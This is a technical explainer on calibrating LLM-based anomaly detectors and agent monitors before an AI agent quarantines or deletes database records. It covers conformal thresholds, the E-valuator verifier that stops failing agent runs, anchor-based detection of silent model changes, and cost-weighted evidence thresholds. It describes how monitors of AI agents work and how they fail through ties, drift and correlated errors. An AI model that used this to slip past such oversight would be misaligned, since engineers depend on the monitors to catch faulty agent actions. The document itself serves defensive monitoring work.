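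Changing how an LLM is asked for its confidence doesn't reliably make that confidence accurate. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites broad evaluations in which prompt wording had large effects and no way of asking for confidence was always best. All this evidence comes from questions with known answers, not from data monitoring, but it gives engineers little reason to treat an LLM's stated 99% confidence as a 1% chance of error.

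### The conformal p-value

A conformal p-value uses only the order of the LLM's scores, so the scores don't have to be calibrated. The engineers set aside n normal examples as a calibration set and have the LLM score them. For a new batch with score s, where higher means more suspicious,

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s)/(n + 1).

The agent flags the batch if p is at most α.

To see why this limits false positives, suppose n is 99 and the new batch is sound. If it is exchangeable with the calibration batches, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 1% chance of scoring highest, which is the only way for p to be as low as 0.01. The formula treats tied calibration batches as if they had scored higher than the new batch. This can raise p but never lower it, so ties can reduce the false positive rate below α but can't push it above. The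 argument doesn't depend on how the LLM works and needs no examples of faults.

Everything else about the retailer's detector has to stay fixed, including the model version, the prompt and the number of answers the agent averages. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), which uses the same kind of test to check whether a text was in a model's training data, fixes the rest of its procedure before anyone sees a score. If the engineers keep rewriting the prompt until the calibration batches get low scores, new batches that are sound will tend to rank too high, and the guarantee no longer holds.

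Exchangeability also means the calibration set can't consist only of easy cases. If the retailer uses only batches that passed its old checks, the set will lack sound but unusual batches, such as those from the Friday before Christmas. The agent will then flag too many of these later.

With n normal examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the agent can't flag anything at the 0.1% level with fewer than 999 examples. To reach the 0.005% rate that would make 95% of the retailer's alarms true, it needs at least 19,999. Collecting 999 examples takes six weeks if batches arrive hourly. If they arrive daily, it takes almost three years, and by then the normal data will probably have changed.

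A calibration set of 999 examples is a bare minimum. The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn, and with 999 examples the threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate depends only on the highest score. If no scores are tied, the actual rate will be more than twice the target for about 14% of calibration sets. With 9,999 examples, the threshold depends on the tenth-highest score, and that share falls to 0.5%.

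### Emails scored by BERT, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, October 2026) compared conformal thresholds with the usual alternatives on 39,935 public emails. One scorer was BERT, a small, older language model, trained on 26,202 of the emails. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o had no such training and returned a probability of phishing for each email.

Bista and colleagues tried four ways to keep the false positive rate at or below 1%. For the first, they chose a threshold for the raw scores using 3,742 validation emails. Two others rescaled the scores on those emails before setting the threshold. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by the same constant, and isotonic regression replaces the scores with a step function that never decreases. For the fourth, the conformal method, they set the threshold on 2,000 separate legitimate emails.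 The test set had 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 unwanted ones. Each cell of the table gives the false positive rate, then the recall.

| Scorer | Distinct scores | Raw threshold | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8%, 99.6% | 0.8%, 99.6% | 1.3%, 99.7% | 0.6%, 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0%, 93.8% | 4.0%, 93.8% | 4.0%, 93.8% | 0.8%, 87.5% |
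| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5%, 88.7% | 1.5%, 88.7% | 1.5%, 88.7% | 0.1%, 56.4% |

Claude gave only 11 distinct scores, none between 0.3 and 0.7. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression can change the score values, but they can't reorder the emails or separate two with the same score, so they flagged the same emails as the raw threshold. The conformal method can't separate tied emails either, but it set a stricter cut-off, which reduced false positives to 0.8% and recall to 87.5%.

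Claude's false positive rate with the raw threshold was 4.0%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, because the validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, enough to measure a rate of 1% to within about half a percentage point. The cause may be the way the code handled ties. If many validation emails share the score that marks off the top 1%, flagging everything at or above that score flags all of them. A raw threshold one step higher might then have worked as well as the conformal one. Bista and colleagues acknowledge that a raw threshold can match the conformal cut-off exactly if someone knows where to set it. The conformal rule's advantage is that it handles ties safely without test labels.

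Coarse scores are a bigger problem at stricter targets. The table shows recall with conformal thresholds.

| Target false positive rate | BERT | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.9% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 87.5% | 56.4% |
| 0.5% | 99.2% | 72.9% | 56.4% |
| 0.1% | 96.8% | 4.0% | 56.4% |

At a target false alarm rate of 0.1%, Claude caught only 4% of the unwanted emails, while BERT caught 96.8%. For an engineer who needs a limit this strict before a deletion, Claude would be a safe but almost useless detector.

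Averaging several answers per email makes the scores finer. Bista and colleagues reran GPT-4o with random variation in its answers. With one answer per email, recall at the 1% target was 28.5%, worse than without random variation. Averaging three answers produced 105 distinct scores instead of 33 and raised recall to 73.2%, with the false positive rate still at 0.5%. This triples the number of LLM calls, and the agent also has to average three answers for each calibration email.

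They also tried breaking ties at random, which raised GPT-4o's recall to 80.0% at a false positive rate of 1.1%. But 17.2% of the decisions then depended on a random draw, and different draws gave different decisions for 7.0% of emails. A random draw seems a poor basis for a change to data that someone may later have to explain.

The conformal threshold made a modest difference for BERT, the well-behaved scorer. When 2% of emails were unwanted, a more realistic share, BERT flagged 83 legitimate emails in every 10,000 with a raw threshold and 58 with the conformal threshold. The share of alarms that were true rose from 70.7% to 77.6%.

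### Shifted sources and newer tests

Bista and colleagues also calibrated the detectors on legitimate emails from one source and tested them on another, using the archive of the energy company Enron and SpamAssassin, a public collection for testing spam filters. The target false positive rate was 1%. BERT's rate was 2.1% when it was calibrated on Enron and tested on SpamAssassin, and GPT-4o's was 1.7% in the opposite direction. Claude stayed below 1% in both directions, though nothing guaranteed that it would.

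If normal data change after calibration, the false positive rate can rise from its target α to at most α + ε, where ε is the largest change in the probability of any event. The same shift matters more when the target is stricter. If ε is 1 percentage point, a target of 1% can roughly double, while a target of 0.1% can rise to 1.1%, which is eleven times as high.

The retailer can't assume that this study's figures will apply to its database. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o are old models by late 2026, and newer ones may give finer scores or separate sound from faulty data better. The task was also screening emails rather than repairing a database. Emails from different sources differed so much in vocabulary that a simple classifier could identify the source 97.7% of the time, so the detectors may have learned to recognise the source instead of the spam. The argument for conformal p-values still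 applies to database records, though recall may differ.

*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) describes a newer test on simulated power grids. Learned agents forecast demand, estimate voltages and control batteries, and a verifier checks their messages with conformal p-values. Without artificial errors in the messages, the false alarm rate stayed within 0.17 percentage points of its target. In one case, a unit error in an agent's message pushed a voltage to 1.067 times its nominal value, above the limit of 1.05. With the verifier running, the voltage reached only 1.043. But the verifier missed most old messages that still looked consistent.

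GridAnchor's scorer is a purpose-built neural network, not an LLM. No published test appears to have applied conformal thresholds to a current LLM's scores for database records.

### Checks written by an LLM

If the retailer lets an LLM write its checks, the engineers can run them on past data and count the false alarms directly. In *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (Berghaus, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 went through roughly 100 versions of a short program in about an hour and kept the one that best detected artificial anomalies in otherwise normal data. The resulting detector for single series compares the fast and slow rhythms in each stretch of data with those of normal stretches. On the TSB-AD benchmark, it scored 53.9 on a measure that covers all possible thresholds, compared with 35.0 for the best of the most similar published methods. It takes about five millionths of a second per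 value on an ordinary processor.

Results on a second benchmark were less one-sided, and KMeans, a much older method, was ahead on some measures for single series. Berghaus also notes that the detectors may miss anomalies unlike the artificial ones used in the search. The study reports no false positive rate at a fixed threshold, so an engineer would still have to set the threshold.

*Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (2026) measured false positives for rules produced with an LLM. The LLM describes an attack in a fixed format, and ordinary code turns the description into a rule. These rules detected 81.5% of attacks and raised no false alarms on harmless traffic. Two systems in which the LLM writes the rules directly detected 72.7% and 69.5% of attacks, with false positive rates of 5.3% and 0.5% respectively. The detection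 rates come from the same recordings that the LLM used to write the rules, so they are weak evidence of how well the rules would detect new attacks.

LLM-written rules often contain programming errors. *Sigma-Hunter* (2026) lists missing conditions, invented field names and logic that matches too much. Tests catch most of these errors. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 13,998 malware detection rules for *Trident* (2026), and 8,648 of them passed a set of checks, including whether a rule matched the sample it came from.

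Testing a written check takes about as much normal data as setting a strict conformal threshold. If a check raises no false alarm on 3,000 independent sound batches, the engineers can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 0.1%. A conformal threshold set at the highest score among 3,000 such batches gives the same confidence. But written checks run much faster. At Amazon, the rules checked 10,000 products in 4 seconds, while Claude took 5 hours, so engineers can test rules on years of history and repeat the test after every change.

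Rules kept because they passed a test can look safer than they are. A rule with a true false positive rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of raising no false alarm on 1,000 sound batches. If the engineers test thousands of candidates, many such rules will pass, so the rules that pass need another test on fresh data. False positive rates can also add up across rules, reaching as much as 8.6% if each of 8,648 rules flags 0.001% of sound batches and any one of them can trigger a write.

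The best hand-written checks test something that must be true, such as that no patient dies before being admitted to hospital or that no two orders have the same order number. An alarm from such a check is false only if the constraint is wrong or the code has a bug. An engineer can look for either problem by reading the check, but a score of 0.9 from an LLM comes with no comparable rule or code to inspect.

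Direct scoring still has an important advantage because an LLM may notice a fault nobody thought to write a check for. For example, it can read a supplier's note about a currency change and connect it with a slight rise in prices. A conformal threshold can control the false alarm rate for such suspicions if engineers have enough sound batches with similar notes to calibrate it. But with scores as coarse as Claude's in the email study, a strict threshold would miss most of the faults that direct scoring is supposed to find.

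For recurring faults, written checks therefore seem the better basis for a write. They can also be combined with conformal p-values, since a program like Berghaus's gives fine-grained scores that don't change from run to run and so avoids the ties that spoiled GPT-4o's results. The engineers can set the program's threshold on a calibration set. Neighbouring values in a series are correlated, so this set should consist of whole batches, each with a single score, rather than individual readings. The agent can keep using the LLM's direct score to decide which batches to investigate. When an investigation confirms a new kind of fault, the LLM can write a check for it, which the engineers can test on past data before the agent acts on its alarms.

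## Keeping an LLM detector calibrated over repeated checks and model updates

Suppose the retailer's agent investigates a suspicious batch of orders in 18 steps, such as counting rows, searching for repeated order numbers and reading the supplier's notes. After each step, an LLM gives the batch a new anomaly score, and the agent quarantines the batch as soon as any score passes a threshold. The engineers set this threshold with conformal p-values so that a single score flags 5% of sound batches.

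The 5% false alarm rate applies to one score at one fixed step, but the agent acts on the highest of 18 scores. As with daily tests of a sound table, the chance of a false alarm grows with each check, and it would reach 60% if the 18 scores were independent. Scores from the same investigation tend to be similar, so the real rate is probably lower, but the engineers can't tell from the calibration how much lower.

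### Calibrating on the highest score of a run

The engineers could use Bonferroni's method and calibrate each step at 5%/18, or about 0.28%. To get conformal p-values that small, they need at least 359 investigations of sound batches. The method is also too strict when neighbouring scores are similar, because it counts nearly the same false alarm several times.

A simpler method is to calibrate the threshold on the highest score from each complete investigation of a sound batch. This works because an investigation raises a false alarm exactly when its highest score passes the threshold. Each investigation contributes only one score, so correlation among the scores within it doesn't invalidate the calibration, and 19 investigations are enough for a 5% false alarm limit.

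*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on an image generator that builds each picture in 18 steps and sometimes reproduces a training image. With a 5% false alarm limit, Bonferroni's method flagged about 2% of harmless runs, while calibration on the highest score flagged 4.4% or 5.0%, depending on the type of score. Both caught more than 99% of the copied images, but calibration on the highest score caught them earlier.

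Each run needs an end, because a monitor that checks a table indefinitely has no final highest score. Engineers can treat each investigation or each day as a run. New runs also have to be about as long as the calibration runs. If someone raises the limit from 18 steps to 40, the highest score of a sound batch will tend to rise, and the old threshold will be too low.

### E-valuator

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, apply this idea to LLM agents that answer questions in several steps. A second model, the verifier, scores the agent's progress after each step. E-valuator turns those scores into a decision to stop the run:

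1. Collect finished runs with their scores, label each by whether the final answer was correct, and split them at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, train a simple classifier for each step. It estimates the probability g that a run will succeed, given all its scores so far.
3. Convert g into a density ratio, M = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π), where π is the share of runs that succeed. M estimates how many times more likely these scores are in a failing run than in a successful one.
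4. On the second half, record the highest M in each successful run, and set the threshold from these values.
5. Stop a new run as soon as its M passes the threshold.

If M were exact, it would be an e-process, and no other e-process would have faster average log growth in failing runs. By Ville's inequality, a threshold of 1/α would then limit the probability of a false alarm to α without calibration. But the classifier only estimates M, so the fourth step is necessary.

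Sadhuka and colleagues define the false alarm rate as the probability of at least one false alarm during a successful run. It is therefore a PFA with one run as its period, and it does not measure the rate per check. E-valuator keeps it at or below α with confidence 1 − δ.

This confidence requires a minimum amount of data. Let c be the value that the highest M exceeds in a share α of successful runs. A threshold below c would cause too many false alarms, and the highest threshold the data can supply is the largest of the n recorded values. Each value has a probability of 1 − α of falling below c, so all n fall below it with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. That probability must be no more than δ:

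(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For α = 1% and δ = 5%, E-valuator needs at least 299 successful runs. For α = 0.1% and the same δ, it needs 2,995. With fewer, it sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that minimum sample sizes of this kind are older than LLM monitoring.

All 299 runs must be in the second half of the data. With an even split and an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, the engineers would have to label about 1,000 runs. A plain conformal threshold at 1% needs only 99 successful runs, but its guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets.

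### Results on six datasets

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on three sets of maths problems and three sets of general or medical questions. The agents were Aviary and OctoTools, which call other programs, and Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned step by step. E-valuator's false alarm rate stayed within every limit tested on all six datasets. The table shows the HotpotQA results, where questions require several searches, at a limit of 40%.

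| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
| Density ratio, threshold from a version of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Raw score, calibrated on whole runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

A 40% limit on false alarms is far too loose for an agent that is about to change data, but the comparison shows that both parts of the method contribute. Calibration kept false alarms within the limit, and the density ratio more than doubled the share of failing runs caught. The verifiers were also weak, ranking a successful run above a failing one only 59% to 70% of the time, depending on the dataset, when guessing would give 50%.

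The benefit of the density ratio is less certain than that of calibration. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested E-valuator again on maths solutions and on conversations with harmful content. The calibrated version stayed within its false alarm limits. A version with a threshold of 1/α exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on solutions by Mistral-7B. On the maths problems, a single calibrated threshold on the raw score caught about as many failures as E-valuator and raised the alarm earlier, roughly halfway through the solution. Sadhuka and colleagues had found E-valuator faster than a calibrated raw score on nearly all their datasets, so the better choice may depend on the verifier.

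Verifier quality mattered more in the same study. With about 30% false alarms, monitors that used a dedicated verifier caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions, while those that used Mistral's confidence in its own words caught about half.

Coarse scores can also make a calibrated monitor useless. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), 25 of 48 agent monitors never raised an alarm on any test run at a 10% false-alarm limit, because too many successful runs had reached the highest risk level. An earlier analysis missed some of these failures because it compared scores at lower numerical precision. Rounding removed the small gap between the threshold and the tied scores, so tied runs counted as alarms.

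### Failing runs and faulty data

E-valuator flags agent runs that are likely to fail, which is a different task from finding faulty data. A false alarm in these tests stopped an agent that would have given the right answer, whereas one at the retailer could spoil a sound batch.

The same calibration works here because its derivation doesn't depend on what the scores measure. The retailer can replace successful runs with investigations of sound batches. With 299 of these investigations in the half that sets the threshold, the engineers can be 95% confident that at most 1% of sound batches will ever trigger a quarantine during an investigation. If the agent investigates 200 sound batches a day, a 1% rate still allows two false quarantines a day.

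The retailer could also use E-valuator as intended, to stop repairs that are going wrong. But the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a repair is right, since 22% of failing runs on HotpotQA never triggered one. Sadhuka and colleagues note that users can swap the two hypotheses to limit missed failures instead of false alarms, but calibration then needs 299 failed runs. An agent that fails in 2% of its repairs would need to make about 15,000 repairs to produce that many.

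### When the model behind the scores changes

A threshold is only valid for the model and prompt that produced the calibration scores. Suppose the retailer's threshold is 0.9, which 1% of sound batches reach, and another 5% score 0.8. If the provider updates the model and those 5% now score 0.9, the false positive rate rises to 6% although the data haven't changed. An edit to the prompt can have the same effect. A downward shift in scores is harder to notice, because the drop in alarms can be mistaken for an improvement in the data.

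Model changes are common, and providers don't always announce them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes in 29 of 189 commercial LLM services, which were checked hourly for more than four months. One provider, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly but couldn't share details. A detector's scores can also shift without a new model version. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a bug degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's responses for a month.

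If the engineers know that the model has changed, they can rescore the stored calibration cases with the new model and set a new threshold. The human labels remain valid, so this requires only new LLM calls. Rescoring works less well when the same LLM also chooses the steps of the investigation, because a new version may choose different steps. If it does, the engineers have to collect new runs.

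### Anchors that only the judge can move

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes adding a second monitor to deal with unannounced changes. In the paper's setting, a company uses an LLM judge to score its AI product's answers and raises an alarm when the scores fall. A fall means that either the product has become worse or the judge has become stricter. At the retailer, the product corresponds to the data and the judge to the LLM detector.

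Before monitoring starts, people score a fixed set of items, the anchors. The current judge then rescores one random anchor at regular intervals, for example after every fifth new item. With all scores between 0 and 1, the gap between judge and human is

g = (judge's score − human score + 1)/2.

The monitor places two bets on each rating scale. The capital of one grows if the judge has become stricter, and the capital of the other grows if it has become more lenient. Each rescored anchor multiplies the first bet's capital by 1 + λ(g₀ − g) and the second's by 1 + λ(g − g₀), where g is the anchor's new gap and g₀ is the average gap over all anchors at the start. The stake λ depends only on earlier anchors. While the judge stays the same, both factors average 1, so each bet is an e-process. Five scales give ten bets, and the monitor raises an alarm when any of them reaches 100, which limits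 the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 10%.

New data can't affect these bets, because the anchors and their human scores never change. A changed judge can affect both monitors, however, and the main alarm may come first. Li therefore waits for a further W items after a main alarm before deciding:

- If the anchors raise an alarm before the main monitor does, or within W items after it, the rule blames the judge.
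- If only the main monitor has raised an alarm by then, the rule blames the product.

When the product and the judge change together, the rule flags only the judge. For the retailer, if the rule flagged the LLM detector, the detector's alarm would be unusable, but the data could still be faulty.

### What the anchors caught

Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot answers, and TL;DR, a set of rated summaries. Each condition had 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items, with any change after item 300. The judge rescored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item. Li compared the method with a rolling z-test at the 5% level, repeated after every anchor, and a Page–Hinkley detector with a threshold calibrated on separate streams.

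| Result | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged streams with a false alarm, rolling z-test | 75% | 67% |
| Unchanged streams with a false alarm, Page–Hinkley | 8% | 3% |
| Unchanged streams with a false alarm, anchored e-process | 3% | 3% |
| Version change detected, Page–Hinkley | 8% | 40% |
| Version change detected, anchored e-process | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt correctly blamed on the judge, W = 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

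The z-test failed because it allowed a 5% chance of error at every look, and each stream had up to 240 looks. The e-process's 3% rate comes from two of 60 streams, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 11%.

The version change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.07. In a separate comparison, Li reports a 97% detection rate on HelpSteer2 rather than 100%, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the change. The main monitor responds only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge couldn't have made it attribute a change to the product. The stricter prompt is a better test of the rule. In half of those 120 runs the product had also become worse, and the rule was still meant to attribute the change to the judge.

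On HelpSteer2, detecting the version change took a median of about 500 items, or 100 rescored anchors. If the retailer's false positive rate had risen from 1% to 6% at the update, the agent would have flagged about 30 sound batches in that time instead of five.

With only 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 items, the method caught the version change in 4 of 60 streams on either dataset. A small anchor set can also lead to the wrong repair. After a large artificial shift towards stricter scores on HelpSteer2, the rule wrongly attributed the shift to the product in 48 of 60 streams with the small set and in none with the full set. Lengthening the wait, W, from 50 items to 300 also reduced wrong verdicts for the stricter prompt on HelpSteer2, from 29 to 10 out of 120.

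The full system cost about 64% as much as running the strong judge on every item. Running a cheap judge on every item accounted for 12.5 percentage points of that, running the strong judge on a 30% sample for 30, and the anchors for 20. A version that cost 21% as much as the strong judge missed most of the real declines in quality. The full system detected 56 of 60 such declines on TL;DR but only 41 of 60 on HelpSteer2.

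These experiments replayed stored scores, so the judge always gave an item the same score. A live judge's scores may vary from call to call, which would make g₀ slightly wrong, and over a long run that error alone could make the bets grow. Scoring each anchor several times at the start and allowing a small tolerance around g₀ should help.

The bets also depend on the average gap, while the retailer's false positive rate depends on the highest scores. An update could therefore push more sound batches above the threshold without changing the average. The retailer could instead bet on how often sound anchors score above the threshold, just as the agent bet on invalid rows.

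### Normal cases that the agent has already cleared

Engineers need fresh examples of sound data from time to time, and the easiest source is the batches the agent let through. But these leave out every sound batch that the agent wrongly flagged. Suppose the first threshold flags 1% of sound batches, and each month the engineers recalibrate at 1% on the batches that passed. The second threshold then flags 1.99% of all sound batches and the twelfth about 11.4%, although each threshold appears to meet the 1% target.

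Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured this effect on six image datasets. They compared three ways of dealing with a few unnoticed anomalies in the calibration sets. The table shows the average false positive rate for a target of 1%.

| Treatment of the calibration set | 1% anomalies | 3% anomalies | 5% anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
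| Leave everything in | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Drop the highest scores without review | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Have people label the 50 highest scores and drop only confirmed anomalies | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Dropping the highest scores did harm because some of the dropped cases were normal, even though the number dropped equalled the true number of anomalies. Leaving the anomalies in was safe but reduced detection. With 5% anomalies, the detector would have caught almost twice as many if the set had been perfectly clean. Having people label the 50 highest scores recovered most of that loss. Fifty labels on randomly chosen cases would have been too few for a 1% threshold.

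The engineers can detect this bias in the randomly held-out batches, where a person reviews every alarm. If the agent flags 36 of 1,000 sound batches there when the target is 1%, the calibration set is probably too clean. The cleared batches alone can't reveal the bias because the evidence is in the batches that the agent flagged.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) describes a method that recalibrates using only labels requested separately from the system's own decisions. The share of cases for which it requests labels shrinks as T^(−1/3) over T checks, which is on the order of 1% for a million checks. The bound on its excess error shrinks at the same rate. This bound may be acceptable for reports, but it is too loose to support a 0.1% limit on deletions.

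### Repeated answers that share an error

An agent may ask the LLM about the same batch several times and treat each answer as new evidence. Suppose the LLM is five times as likely to answer "faulty" for a faulty batch as for a sound one. One "faulty" answer then has an e-value of 5. The e-values of five independent "faulty" answers would multiply to 3,125, but if the model only repeats its first answer, the combined e-value is still 5.

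Models repeat themselves, even when they are wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports that the small model LLaMA-3-8B gave 97.3% of answers the same score in all three tries, but its scores for maths answers barely correlated with human ratings. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines errors that a model repeats in all 15 further attempts.

Asking different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, their votes are worth

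k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. With φ at 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.18 votes, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time.

Treating several judges' votes on the same item as independent can make weak evidence look statistically significant. In one example from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges cast 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of answers. A test that treated every vote as independent gave a z-value of 2.03 (two-sided p-value of about 4%), while treating each pair as one observation gave 1.52 (about 13%).

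Engineers can measure these shared errors on labelled batches. They can also avoid the problem by calibrating on whole runs, as E-valuator does, because the calibration runs contain the same repeated errors as new runs.

### New kinds of data

An unchanged LLM can also become less accurate on new cases. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift too, and defines it as a fixed judge agreeing less with people as the cases change. Li's anchors can't detect it. When the retailer starts to sell garden furniture, the LLM may give high anomaly scores to correct orders for parasols, while its scores for the old anchors don't change.

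Fresh human labels can reveal the problem. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company that has people label about 300 items a week. The sample covers every decision the judge can make and favours new products, where drift is most likely. During a large live test, the judge stayed within the range of human disagreement every week, but the reviewers found types of error that the agreement scores had missed. A retailer that copies this scheme has to weight the results before estimating a false positive rate, because the sample deliberately over-represents new and rejected items.

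Labels arrive after the agent has processed the new cases, so label-based protection doesn't cover the first batches of a new product. A separate input monitor can flag those batches as unfamiliar, but it can't be used to check whether the LLM's scores for them are still reliable.

Engineers can easily spot a shortage of confirmed normal cases by counting them before the agent starts. If the retailer has 40 investigations of sound parasol batches, it can't support a 1% limit for parasols with useful confidence. It could add 259 investigations of clothing batches to reach 299, but it would then have to assume that both kinds of batch produce similar scores. With 40 parasol runs, the engineers could notice a large difference in scores but easily miss a small one.

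Even with plenty of labels, calibration depends on some assumptions. Reviewers may all make the same mistake, for instance by relying on the same wrong supplier document, and past runs don't guarantee that the next one will resemble them. When a supplier sends its first file in a new format, the engineers have no calibrated false alarm rate for it, however high the LLM's score.

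## How much evidence each kind of write needs

Engineers who know a detector's false alarm rate still have to decide whether it is low enough for the write the agent is about to make. A wrong quarantine wastes a few minutes of someone's time, but a wrong deletion can lose records permanently.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that a batch is faulty, L the harm of leaving a real fault alone, and C the harm of a wrong write. Assume for now that the write fully repairs a real fault. Leaving the batch alone then costs pL on average and writing costs (1 − p)C, so the agent should write when

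pL > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C/(C + L).

Suppose leaving a fault in place does the retailer 100 units of harm, a wrong deletion does 10,000, and a wrong quarantine does 5. The agent then needs a probability above 99% that the fault is real before it deletes data, but only about 5% before it quarantines data.

Real faults are rare, so the evidence has to be much stronger than these percentages suggest. If one batch in 1,000 is faulty, the starting odds of a fault are 1 to 999. A deletion needs odds of 100 to 1, so the evidence has to multiply the starting odds by about 100,000. This multiplier is called the likelihood ratio. A quarantine needs odds of only 1 to 20, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 50.

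A monitor that detects 95% of faulty batches and flags 1% of sound ones has a likelihood ratio of 95. If one batch in 1,000 is faulty, about 91% of its alarms are false, but quarantining the flagged batches is still worthwhile at these costs. With 10,000 batches a day, quarantining saves 950 on the 9.5 true alarms and costs about 500 on the 99.9 false ones. Deleting the flagged batches would also save 950, but the false alarms would cost the retailer about a million.

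In practice, deletion needs even more evidence, because it can be the wrong repair even when the fault is real. The 99% requirement has to apply to the probability that the fault is real and deletion is the right repair. If deletion is right for only 95% of real faults of this kind, that probability can't exceed 95%, however strong the alarm is.

The agent can quarantine instead of deleting. Suppose a correct quarantine still leaves a harm of 10 because customers have to wait for their orders. Compared with quarantining, deleting then reduces harm by 10 if the fault is real and increases it by 9,995 if it isn't. Deleting is therefore the better choice only if the probability that the fault is real is above 99.9%, which requires a likelihood ratio of about one million.

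### Shiryaev's rule for evidence that arrives over time

Shiryaev's test applies a probability threshold to a stream. It assumes that a fault starts at each check with a small fixed probability ρ. If Oₙ is the odds that a fault has started by check n, and Λₙ is the likelihood ratio of the newest data, then

Oₙ = (Oₙ₋₁ + ρ)/(1 − ρ) × Λₙ, with O₀ = 0.

The fraction accounts for the chance that a fault has started since the last check. Shiryaev proved in the 1960s that stopping when the probability of a fault passes a threshold minimises the false alarm probability plus a fixed penalty for each check of delay.

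Suppose ρ is 1 in 1,000 and five checks in a row each have a likelihood ratio of 10. The probability of a fault rises to 1.0%, 9.9%, 52.7%, 91.8% and 99.1% after successive checks. With the simple thresholds of 5% and 99%, the agent could quarantine after the second check and delete after the fifth.

These odds, divided by ρ, follow almost the same formula as the Shiryaev–Roberts sum. An agent that already calculates that sum can therefore multiply it by ρ to approximate the odds. A sum of 50 then corresponds to a probability of about 5%, and a sum of 100,000 to about 99%.

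The cost rule compares writing now with never writing. At the break-even probability neither is better, so an agent that can wait without much harm should collect more evidence and write only once the probability is higher. A quarantined batch does little further harm while the agent investigates, which makes waiting easier to justify.

### Error limits that don't need a prior

The main objection to the cost rule is that engineers often have to guess how common faults are. Suppose they assume one faulty batch in 1,000 when the true figure is one in 10,000. At a likelihood ratio of 100,000, the odds of a fault are then 10 to 1 instead of 100 to 1. About 9% of deletions at the threshold are wrong, and a deletion there causes an average loss of 909 to prevent an average loss of 91. An error limit such as a PFA holds regardless of how common faults are.

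But an error limit doesn't account for costs. Suppose the agent deletes at an e-process threshold of 1,000. If the e-value is a likelihood ratio and one batch in 1,000 is faulty, a batch that just reaches the threshold is as likely to be sound as faulty. On average, deleting it would cost 5,000 and save 50. The same threshold is 20 times as high as a quarantine needs, and reaching it takes about 73 more rows in the example of invalid rows.

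The cost rule can also permit more mistakes than a company would tolerate. If the retailer checks 10,000 batches a day and deletes at a likelihood ratio of 100,000, it could delete up to 36 sound batches a year. By its own estimates the retailer breaks even, since catching 3,650 real faults saves 365,000 and the 36 wrong deletions cost about as much. But a company that loses 36 batches of invoices may find that it underestimated the cost of a wrong deletion.

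To keep the chance of even one such deletion in a year below 1%, the engineers would have to raise the threshold to about 365 million. For the bet on invalid rows, reaching that threshold takes about 477 rows instead of 279. Where evidence accumulates this quickly, they can satisfy both the cost rule and a strict error limit. They can also allow for errors in their guesses about the prior or the costs, since a threshold ten times higher than necessary takes only about 56 more rows to reach.

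A calibrated LLM detector can't reach such thresholds with a single alarm. If it detects a share d of faults at a false positive rate α, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of d/α, which is at most 1/α. A ratio of 100,000 therefore requires a false positive rate of at most 0.001%, and setting a conformal threshold for that rate takes at least 99,999 sound batches. For a ratio of 50, a rate just under 2% is enough if the detector catches nearly every fault.

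### Acting, waiting and asking

An agent that is unsure can wait or ask a person. Suppose a review adds a loss of 20 and the reviewer is always right. If p is the probability that the batch is bad, the expected loss is 100p from leaving it alone and 10,000(1 − p) from deleting it. When choosing between those two actions, the agent should leave the batch alone if p is below 20%, delete it if p is above 99.8%, and ask in between. It should never ask whether to quarantine a batch, because the better of quarantining and doing nothing has an expected loss below 5 at every probability.

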